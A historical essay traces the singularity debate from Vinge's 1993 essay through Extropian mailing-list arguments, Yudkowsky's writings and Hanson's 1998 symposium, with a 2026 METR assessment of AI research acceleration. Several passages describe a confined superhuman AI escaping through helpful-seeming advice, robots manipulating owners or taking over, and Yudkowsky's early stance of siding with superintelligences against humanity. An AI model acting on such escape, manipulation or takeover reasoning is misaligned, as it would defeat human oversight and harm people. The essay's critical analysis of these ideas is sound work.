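# The singularity debate from Vinge's 1993 essay to 2000

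## Vinge's 1993 essay and how it reached the Extropians

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which people create minds more intelligent than their own, after which events move too fast and too strangely for ordinary humans to follow. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published the idea under that name in 1983. In 1993 he gave its best-known statement, predicting that the technology for superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. For the rest of the 1990s a fairly small number of people argued over the prediction, mostly on email lists and personal web pages. Many of them belonged to the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists (people who hold that humans may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits).

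### Where the word came from

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and specialised in distributed computing. On a page of his university site titled *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called his January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He then built the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) around the idea. Its characters are in stasis during the event and return to an empty Earth. Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the Extropians' email list, recalled in 1998 that he first met the singularity in that book. He noticed that artificial intelligence does not seem to cause it there. The character who lived closest to the event describes a technology resembling telepathy, which appeared to be joining everyone on Earth into a single group mind.

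In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited two predecessors, one of whom was the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled that von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had only ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself saw the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would merely get more riches than they could absorb.

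Vinge drew more heavily on the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge quoted that forecast in 1993 without mentioning that only a few years of the century remained. He disputed that such a machine would be docile, writing that it would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools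 of rabbits or chimpanzees.

### The argument of the essay

Vinge saw four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- Engineers build computers that are awake and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The interface between person and computer becomes so intimate that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

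Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. This is a weaker reason than it seems, because by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and a stall in hardware would block all three.

Vinge compared humans with animals to explain why a superhuman mind should change the pace of everything else. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the only way to test a variation is to let it live or die. Humans can test options in their heads and discard the bad ones, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution would. Minds that could run such simulations much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. These minds could also work on making more intelligent minds, and Vinge saw no reason why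 they would not do so, on a shrinking time scale. He thought that developments people had put a million years off would probably come in the next century, and that the crucial part of the change might take a month or a day.

The comparison makes it plausible that a better thinker would bring faster progress, but it does not show that progress would run away. For that, the searchers would also have to improve at least as fast as further gains in intelligence became harder to find. Vinge did not estimate that difficulty, and neither did Good in the passage Vinge quoted.

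Vinge drew a second conclusion from the speed of the change, the unknowability claim, which holds that at the singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His evidence came from his own trade, "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had once been able to set their unimaginable futures millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation ran into what he called an opaque wall quite soon. Later in the essay he nevertheless guessed that the minds beyond the wall would communicate at bandwidths far above speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink to suit the problem.

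Vinge based his dates on the growth of computer power, which had followed a steady curve for decades. He took his reading of that curve from *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. The science-fiction writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying for thirty years that results were thirty years away. Vinge therefore gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

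Vinge reported that at a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that machines would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years. That means between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes fifteen years and a factor of ten billion takes fifty. In the second case, Vinge feared that chip design might become too complex for anyone to automate. Growth in computer power would then level off early in the 2000s, leaving very powerful hardware that never woke up.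 He said the same might happen if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose, both known for arguments against machine minds, were right.

Vinge thought that writing the software would take many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind differs in the quality of its thought. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed would probably not produce one human insight even after a thousand years of canine life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that guesses about the world after the singularity should be based on the strong kind.

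Vinge doubted that even the weak kind of superhuman intelligence could be contained. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology famous, had proposed physically confining superhuman machines or binding them with rules, so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Over some years of thought, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with advice that sounded helpful and also made escape possible.

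Vinge had a different objection to building rules into the machine's mind, in the manner of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would favour the more able and more dangerous machine. He used the same reasoning against trying to prevent the singularity. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

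This is a good argument about rivals who cannot trust one another. Vinge also applied it to a world in which every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it", but he gave no separate reason for that case. If all of them were afraid, it is less clear who the somebody else would be. The argument about rules depends on how much making a machine safe would reduce its ability, which he did not estimate.

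Vinge thought that humans might go extinct, and that this might not be the worst outcome. In a posthuman world, the dominant beings would descend from humans or their machines and far surpass humans. They might still use human-level minds as components, some so devoted to a single task that in 1993 they would have been put in a mental hospital. Because small actions can have large effects, he thought people might be able to set initial conditions that made events go less badly, though he admitted that nobody could be sure which actions were the right ones.

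Vinge had hoped to find a safer path in intelligence amplification, his term for using computers and networks to strengthen human thought. He judged it probably much easier than artificial intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a person, and he proposed projects such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. By the end of the essay, he no longer claimed that this path was safer. He wrote that amplified individuals could form a sinister elite, and that because humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

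### How the text travelled

Vinge gave the paper at the VISION-21 Symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA put it in the published proceedings and on its technical reports server. At about this time Stewart Brand, who was guest-editing an issue of *Whole Earth Review*, asked Vinge for a piece on his current views. Brand wrote that the idea of a singularity had haunted him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*. Vinge revised the symposium paper, and the magazine ran it that winter as *Technological Singularity* (1993, volume 81, pages 88 to 95). In his introduction, Brand said he knew no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

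Both versions carried a notice permitting copies. The symposium notice let anyone reproduce, translate and distribute the whole article in any medium, and the magazine notice allowed noncommercial copying of the complete piece. Moravec, whose estimates Vinge had relied on, put the *Whole Earth Review* version on his own pages at Carnegie Mellon. Readers with an internet connection therefore needed neither the magazine nor the proceedings, and most people likely to be interested had a connection in 1993 and 1994.

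### The Extropians

Max More, a philosopher who signed his early articles Max T. O'Connor, founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and edited it. The name plays on "entropy", a measure of disorder in physics. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page of the magazine's contents, lists seventeen issues up to 1996. The issues covered life extension, nanotechnology, neural networks and digital money, and their politics were strongly libertarian. Issue 6 printed the first "Extropian Principles" and issue 9 announced the Extropy Institute.

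The Extropians' email list started in 1991. It was private, and members could not forward a message without its writer's permission. A single digest of messages could run to fifty kilobytes or more and cover anything from free will to vegetarian diets. The list's software dated messages by counting years from the publication of Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* in 1620, so 1993 was the year 373.

Members could have learned about Vinge from his earlier work. By 1993 his *Omni* piece was ten years old and the novel seven, and Finney, a prominent member, recalled getting the idea from the novel. The list also ran the Hawthorne Exchange, a market in which members used play money to trade shares in reputations. The Extropians Digest (1993) of 9 August, months before the essay came out in *Whole Earth Review*, lists a share called VINGE that last traded at 0.20, compared with 2.00 for DRXLR. The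 listing shows that members knew Vinge's name, but not how many of them believed his prediction.

Histories of transhumanism often credit Mark Potts, who also wrote as Mark Plus, with coining "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the singularity. Reboil's list includes both names as contributors, and issues 7 to 9 carried columns of newly invented words, where the term would have fit. But no title from those years contains it, so the attribution is plausible but the date is unconfirmed.

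The singularity appears only twice in the magazine's titles. Issue 11 printed Michael Price's article on traversable wormholes, whose subtitle included "post-Singularity phase change", a phrase an editor would use there only if readers would recognise it. Issue 13 printed the second half of David Krieger's conversation with David Ross as "Souls, Cyberspace, Sins, & Singularity". Uploading, the copying of a human mind from a brain into a computer, appeared in more titles, in issues 9, 11, 13 and 14. Issue 15 collected "Future Forecasts" from seven contributors, among them Drexler, More, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford and the computer scientist Nick Szabo.

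Robin Hanson's "If Uploads Come First", in issue 13 (1994), was the article on uploads that mattered most for the later debate. Hanson supposed that engineers learn to model the small parts of a brain, and so to copy a whole one, before anyone learns to write an intelligent program. Such copying would need no theory of how thinking works. Because uploads could be duplicated like any other software, the supply of workers would grow as fast as people could pay for computers, and competition would push wages down towards the cost of running one more copy. Uploads content to multiply and live on little would come to outnumber the rest, making Darwinian selection of human values a strong force again. Total wealth would still rise. Hanson concluded that humans would gain more by admitting the uploads, with a tax if necessary, than by trying to hold them back.

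Hanson's scenario does not require a mind smarter than a human. Cheap copying alone causes the upheaval, and he worked out its effects with ordinary economics, assuming that supply, demand and selection would continue to operate. If that assumption is right, at least one way of reaching a posthuman world is much more predictable than Vinge's opaque wall suggests.

### The list in the summer of 1993

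The digests of July and August 1993 contain little about the singularity by that name, but members argued continually about its parts. On 16 July Hanson asked them which dangers from the technologies they expected were most serious (Extropians Digest, 17 July 1993). His suggestions ranged from runaway nanomachines and disobedient AI to wars with aliens, and already included wage competition from uploads. Rich Walker, who worked in robotics, worried about the first fifteen years of capable robots, when machines might replace nine workers in ten before governments noticed. Edward O'Connell imagined someone who uploads, makes a dungeon of enslaved copies of himself and undercuts every free worker.

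A week later Moravec sent the list a draft chapter from a book in progress. In it, robots bound by built-in laws supported a peaceful humanity on Earth, while their unbound descendants competed in space. Hanson replied on 25 July (Extropians Digest, 26 July) that the two halves were inconsistent. He saw no reason why people who could impose laws on robots on Earth would not impose them in space too, or why competition that defeated every such law in space would spare Earth. Moravec largely conceded the point. He answered in the Digest of 27 July that in the easiest future the robots take over as soon as they can, and that his arrangement only delayed this for a while in one protected place.

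The members also argued about how to control a robot smarter than its owner. Moravec proposed an internal reward that would make the robot feel good whenever a module in its mind judged its owner to be happy. Steve Witham doubted that anyone could specify what the owner wanted with enough subtlety. Edgar Swank, in the Extropians Digest of 1 August, agreed that the owner's happiness was a dangerous goal. He preferred a compulsion to follow orders, since the owner could at least cancel a foolish one. He granted that a clever robot might manipulate people into giving the orders it liked, and proposed ordering it to confess this, but that would work only if the robot already obeyed orders reliably.

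Peter McCluskey thought the scheme depended on how the first AI came about. If programmers designed it piece by piece, in the classical way, a module for obedience might be feasible. But he expected the first AI to come from neural networks and simulated evolution, or from uploading. He thought uploads would refuse to serve, and he could not see how anyone would check that a trained network's conditioning had worked as intended. In the Extropians Digest of 27 July, he wrote that his chief fear was of AI that harmed humanity, out of hostility or indifference, before he and his friends could upload. McCluskey's message has aged best of all these, because developers now train their systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and verifying what the training has produced is still an unsolved problem.

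Witham also argued that AIs would dominate the economy very soon after the first one reached human level, because suitable computers would probably already exist in large numbers when the software was ready. Once a single copy reached a public file server, the AIs' dominance would be assured. Vinge's essay also assumed that software would lag behind hardware, but did not draw this conclusion. Witham's version requires only that people can copy the AI, not that it can redesign itself. Krieger was more sceptical. He expected no machine worth talking to until computers were as complex as the brain, and he thought they would then have to imitate its structure to some extent.

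### A looser meaning

The word's meaning shifted as it spread. In July 1994 a subscriber to the Cypherpunks list, a neighbouring forum on cryptography and privacy, asked what the singularity was, and Perry Metzger, a regular among the Extropians, answered. Metzger wrote that progress is accelerating and that the acceleration is itself increasing, so that at some point in the next century more will change in an hour than in all of history up to the present. The world would then become incomprehensible "TO US", though the people alive at the time would presumably not notice. Gostin (1994) quoted this answer in a reply and added a sketch of a curve that runs into a vertical line a little after 2050.

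This account no longer includes superhuman minds. It is closer to von Neumann's remark than to Vinge's definition and, unlike Vinge's, is open to the objection that steady exponential growth never becomes vertical. Vinge later told the Australian writer Damien Broderick that his own singularity was "really quite limited" and did not require vertical growth.

Daniel Clemmensen's web essay *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), last updated on 20 April of that year, combined the two meanings again. He began with the mathematical one, using the function 1/x, which has a singularity at zero, where it has no value. He said that technical progress normally follows an exponential curve, which inventions such as printing and the computer occasionally steepen. The singularity would be the invention that produces more such inventions in rapid succession. He conceded that this would not be a true mathematical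 singularity, but said that progress would be too fast for the difference to matter.

The trigger in Clemmensen's account was a technological entity modestly more intelligent than the cleverest human, with intelligence defined as technical creativity. He expected it to begin as a partnership between people and software on the internet, much like Vinge's amplification, with the humans supplying goals and judgement. This needed no breakthrough in the science of the mind, and he thought existing screens, joysticks and microphones would probably be enough. Once the partnership passed that threshold of intelligence, he expected it to rewrite its own software and take over the internet's computers within hours. It would then buy control of suitable companies and order new machine tools, which he thought would take a planner of only human ability between a few days and three weeks.

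Clemmensen wanted this to happen as early as possible. He reasoned that delay would probably not save anyone if the resulting being turned out bad, and would mean losing everyone who died in the meantime if it turned out good. This conclusion follows only if nothing people do beforehand affects whether the being is good or bad. Clemmensen believed nothing would, because either a rival group would finish first while the careful one hesitated, or the being would outgrow whatever its makers had put into it. The first reason is Vinge's argument from competition. The second contradicts Vinge's remark about avalanches, and Clemmensen supported it with little more than his conviction that such a being would be beyond human comprehension.

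## Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" (1996) and the replies to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer, soon became a louder advocate than Clemmensen of bringing on the Singularity as early as possible. He had grown up hoping to upload himself and wander through his favourite fantasy and science fiction worlds. Then he borrowed Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. Yudkowsky recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998) that on page 47 he read Vinge's prediction that extrapolation would break down and the world would "pass beyond our understanding". He decided at once that Vinge was right, and his next thought was that he had found his life's work.

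Yudkowsky put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web before the end of 1996. He announced it in *Sites* (1996), a message to the Extropians list on 18 November, and summarised its claims there. He claimed that beings smarter than humans are utterly incomprehensible to humans, so discussing life after the singularity is futile. He offered instead an "Interim Meaning of Life", which is to get to the singularity as fast as possible. He called it interim because he did not know the real meaning of life and expected smarter minds to find it.

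Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* is dated 27 May 2001. Unless the revised text is named, the passages discussed here come from the earlier text, as he and Robin Hanson copied them into mailing-list messages in 1996 and 1998.

Several members of the list thought the essay sounded like religion, and one told Yudkowsky that there was no heaven and would be no singularity. Yudkowsky replied on 2 December 1996 that he was not telling anyone to sit and wait. He wanted people to work on enhancing human intelligence, then on nanotechnology, faster computers and AI, in that order, because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI. He said they should leave other questions, such as how to revive people frozen after death, to the "Powers", a word he borrowed from Vinge's fiction for superintelligences.

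His evidence that such minds are incomprehensible was largely personal. After years of rereading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he was still finding things he had missed. He had also needed days to write a program that he later fixed in fifteen minutes, when his mind was working better, and he asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. These experiences suggest that a smarter mind is hard to match or keep up with, but they do not show that it is beyond understanding, since he understood a little more of the book each time he read it.

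### Four years to infinity

The passage that drew the most argument was a calculation about computer speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985. In Yudkowsky's version, human researchers, whose brains never get any faster, have been doubling the speed of computers every two years. Suppose that computers become as good at this research as people are. They spend two years on the next doubling, and then they think twice as fast. The doubling after that again takes them two years of thinking, but only one year passes on the calendar. The next takes six months, then three, and so on:

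2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite, a singularity in the literal mathematical sense.

The early text put human-equivalent computers at around 2035. *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996) is an open letter, written ten days after the announcement, to a technologist whom *Fortune* had interviewed. In it, Yudkowsky used a doubling time of eighteen months, so the successively halved doubling times add up to three years. He put the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and the final three years bring the date to his answer of approximately 2025. The revised text gives 2021, as quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), a blog post that compared the argument to a joke forecast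 in which Elvis impersonators make up a third of humanity by 2019.

Yudkowsky had made a similar joke. In the *Fortune* letter he called his own arguments "actually totally implausible". He said they were too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria also doubles but does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think.

Hanson had raised a more exact objection two days before the announcement. He pointed out that the outcome depends on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder. If the difficulty rises fast enough, smarter beings will take longer over each improvement than their predecessors did. Yudkowsky answered that nobody needs extra intelligence to outrun a task, however it scales: "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". But his calculation works only if every doubling takes the same amount of work as the one before, and Hanson was questioning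 that kind of assumption.

An illustration of our own shows how much depends on it. Let each doubling need r times as much work as the last. The researchers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the one before, and for r below 2 the total is

2 + 2(r/2) + 2(r/2)² + … = 2/(1 − r/2) years.

The total time is Yudkowsky's four years when r = 1, eight years when r = 1.5, and forty when r = 1.9. At r = 2, the growing difficulty cancels the growing speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential, as it was before the computers took over. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Runaway growth is therefore possible even if difficulty rises considerably, but Yudkowsky gave no reason to think that r is below 2.

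### The exchange of 18 September 1998

Hanson returned to the passage two years later, while running a discussion of Vinge's ideas on the list. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, then tested it against history. He argued that if the speed of hardware progress depends on the total amount of thinking in the world, it should have risen with population. But the population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in doubling times, and for most of history it had grown while computers did not improve at all. If the speed depends only on the thinking that goes into hardware research, doubling times should have shrunk as the number of researchers grew. Hanson believed they had not, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

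These are good objections to a model in which progress depends on the number of people at work. Yudkowsky's computers, however, think faster, which is not quite the same as adding researchers. Doubling one researcher's speed avoids the interference and duplicated work that come with adding a second. But a faster researcher still has to wait for factories and experiments, which do not speed up with thought, so the difference only partly saves Yudkowsky's calculation.

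Damien Sullivan, a Caltech student and another regular on the list, attacked Yudkowsky's description of the people behind Moore's law as "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and Sullivan doubted that they could have built current chips without the earlier ones. The feedback was therefore already part of the exponential curve of Moore's law, and he saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

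Yudkowsky conceded that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He wrote that he had meant the calculation as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument for it. But he still thought events would move faster than it implied, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought. He also wrote that he expected the singularity because he personally thought he could bring it about, a reason his critics could not check. Given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce an AI of more than human scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

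Yudkowsky later came closer to his critics. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had much better or much worse computers on their desks. He expected the doubling time to move from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen or nineteen, because computing power was not what limited their research. This agrees with Sullivan that faster tools alone cause no explosion, but it leaves open what happens when the computers replace the engineers. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* centers on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves when it puts its gains back into improving itself. Hanson had asked nearly the same question in November 1996.

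### Evidence from 2026

For thirty years this dispute had almost no data, because no machine did enough AI research to measure. In 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

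The estimate rests on an index of benchmark scores. METR calculated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had also influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

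The finding supports Yudkowsky's general claim that machines which help with research can greatly raise the rate of progress. It is much weaker evidence for his series, in which each speed-up causes another. A single doubling of the rate would look the same if AI had sped up research once and its effect had then levelled off. Evidence for the series would be a further rise in the rate, caused by the models that the faster research had produced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, partly because METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but one year is little data for estimating anything like r. METR also measured scores on well-specified tasks, while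 Yudkowsky's calculation was about hardware speed.

### Whether people could understand such minds

Sullivan had also disputed the essay's first claim, that smarter minds are incomprehensible, in a November 1996 post called "Counter-Yudkowsky". The essay's case that discussing the future is futile depends on this claim. Sullivan based his argument on the universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can carry out any calculation another computer can, given enough time and memory. An old machine with four kilobytes is slower than a new one with sixteen megabytes, but with extra memory it could run the same programs. Sullivan thought that people, or many of them, are universal in this sense. The Powers might think faster and hold more in mind at once, but a broad-minded human could understand anything they did, given time and data. He saw a difference in kind between a wristwatch and any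 computer, but thought that only faith could justify belief in a similar gap between humans and anything above them.

On 30 November Yudkowsky asked whether a person with no visual cortex, who could not even imagine a flat picture, could understand an Escher print. He thought so, but only as an intellectual puzzle about constraints. He suggested that a Power might likewise casually invent something that a human with unlimited memory would need billions of lifetimes to grasp at all.

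In a message of 3 December, Sullivan thanked Yudkowsky for the terms and distinguished what a mind can invent from what it can comprehend. He thought future minds could invent far more than people could in any practical time, but that people would be able to understand the results, at least in theory. He did not think a singularity had to be completely incomprehensible. If someone turned the Earth into a vast brain and used it to solve a single game of FreeCell, he wrote, everyone could understand what had happened, and he would still call it a singularity.

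Yudkowsky replied the same day with a model of how minds might differ. In this model, every mind takes in some ideas as single units and builds its other thoughts from them. In what he called a Perceptual Transcend, the complicated structures of one generation become the units of the next, so a mind could take in all of human knowledge at a glance, as people take in a picture. He thought human brains could only simulate such thoughts, and that this would take them billions of years. Sullivan answered that this conceded his point. He argued that a dog given a billion years would never reach human thought, whereas Yudkowsky now allowed that humans could simulate the Powers.

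Sullivan was right in principle, if people really are universal reasoners. But this matters little in practice, because nobody has a billion years or unlimited memory, and a person can follow every step of a calculation without grasping what it is about. Yudkowsky's claim that discussion is futile, however, also requires that people can predict nothing useful about minds whose thoughts they cannot follow. They often can, as when a weak chess player predicts that a grandmaster will win.

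### Seed AI

By September 1998 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about how the singularity would come about. He wrote on 12 September that enhancing people was slow, because technology has to improve brains before the brains can improve the technology, and the surgical methods he had in mind would have to start in infancy. He now expected the singularity to come from a seed AI, a program that can improve its own design and may start far below human ability. In his comment for the written symposium on Vinge that Hanson organised that year, he said the final stage might take a fraction of a second.

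Yudkowsky explained the mechanism of self-improvement in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), his follow-up to the symposium. It depends on the computing power available to the program, how efficiently the program uses that power, and the intelligence that results. A more intelligent program can rewrite its own code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent. If each gain is smaller than the last, the program gets stuck. Beyond what he called the Transcend Point, each gain is large enough to sustain the next, and eventually the program can design better hardware too.

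Yudkowsky expected the main obstacle to be getting the program to understand its own architecture. He cited EURISKO, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, which could not program itself to handle new subjects. Max More had doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much greater, and Yudkowsky thought this the best objection anyone had raised. He admitted that all humans are about equally intelligent, so perhaps every mind gets stuck near that level. But he answered that human brains do not rewire themselves, so their limits are weak evidence about a program that does. A program with human-level understanding could also search millions of possibilities in the background, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov had the computer Deep Blue inside his head. Yudkowsky concluded that More could be right, but that any halt at the human level would last ten years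 at most.

This account is more careful than the doubling sum because it gives the conditions under which the process would stop. It also differs from what METR found in 2026, where AI speeds up a company of researchers who build the next model. METR's finding more closely resembles the slower loop between intelligence and technology than a program rewriting itself in a fraction of a second.

### Whose side to be on

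Yudkowsky opened his symposium comment by warning that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He did not know whether superintelligences would upgrade people or take them apart for their atoms, but if it came down to "Us or Them", he would side with the superintelligences.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for this in the message of 3 December 1996. He argued that most goals serve other goals. For example, a person crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. The chain ends in wants that evolution put there and that nobody has justified. A mind that questions all its goals would look for one that justifies itself and holds for every observer. If it found such a goal, it might drop whatever its makers had built in and act ethically. In the symposium comment he added that superintelligences would be better than humans at discovering the ultimate good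 and bringing it about. Any reason they had that was good enough to justify exterminating people would also persuade those people, if they were as intelligent as the superintelligences.

Sullivan asked how Yudkowsky could know that a Power which found the meaning of life would be ethical, when he did not know what that meaning was. This inference is the weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument, because a mind may look for a goal that justifies itself and find none, and even if one exists, something has to make the mind care about it. Yudkowsky granted in the comment that morality might be arbitrary and depend on the observer, in which case he "could be suicidally wrong". In his comment for the same symposium, Nick Bostrom took the opposite view, that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it.

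Yudkowsky also had a technical case against giving an AI fixed goals. The symbols that express a goal can change their meaning as the AI changes. An order to serve humans is no protection if "humans" comes to include robots, or "serve" comes to mean exterminate. An AI with an imposed goal would keep pursuing it after such an error. He thought that an AI whose goals all rested on reasoning would lose its reasons to act when the reasoning failed, and stop. The danger he described is real, but the remedy assumes that faulty reasoning would leave the AI with no goals instead of bad ones.

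### From the plan to the institute

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) then set out the technologies, efforts and resources needed to reach the Singularity, and proposed an institution to carry out the work. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. In a note added to the plan, he wrote that much of it had become obsolete, including the idea of starting an AI industry, and that the institute did not then intend to develop its software as open source.

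Yudkowsky had begun to lose confidence earlier that things would end well for humans. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted on 7 September 1998, he said that he had got large chunks of the 1996 essay wrong. He had been sure that the Powers would be ethical and had taken this to mean that he would survive. He still believed they would be ethical, but now thought they might erase humanity for the sake of simple efficiency. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity was nevertheless much the same whether he put the probabilities at 0% or 90%.

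Yudkowsky later gave up his belief that the Powers would be ethical. On his personal website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and says that the singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. He explains his newer view with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. By the same reasoning, a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep the motives it started with. On this view, more intelligence does not lead a machine to the true good, and the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine everything that comes after it. Yudkowsky therefore took up the problem he had once wanted to leave to the Powers, and set out to develop a formal theory of how a mind could rewrite itself, including the part that does the rewriting.

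## The 1998 symposium on Vinge's singularity

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore focused the discussion on one person's ideas. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in at most 1,500 words each, and 13 did. Vinge answered all of them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians list. Hanson (1998) gave members about three weeks' notice in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* so that they could read up on the subject.

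The commentators included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the writer Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the AI theorist Alexander Chislenko, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen and the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg. McCluskey, Sullivan, Yudkowsky, Mitchell Porter and Hanson also contributed. Hanson had invited Good, Moravec, Drexler and Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but none of them took part. Neither did the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian. The symposium therefore lacked several of the people whose technical forecasts the argument relied on, and Hanson, then at Berkeley's School of Public Health, had to supply most of the economics.

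### What the word meant

Bostrom thought that people were using one word for several different things. In his comment, which More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, later reprinted, he separated three claims:

- Verticality: at some point, technology begins to develop extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: people create superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: beyond some point, nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

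Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which were part of the definition. If superhuman machines arrived and progress became very fast, but people could still predict a good deal, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it.

Broderick passed on a different list, drawn up by Sandberg. In the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is when the S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which events become too strange to foresee. The Inflexion Point is almost the opposite of Bostrom's verticality, so two people could agree that a singularity was coming while one expected progress to accelerate and the other expected it to slow. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version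 because it made people feel helpless and ended discussions the way "It is the Will of God" does.

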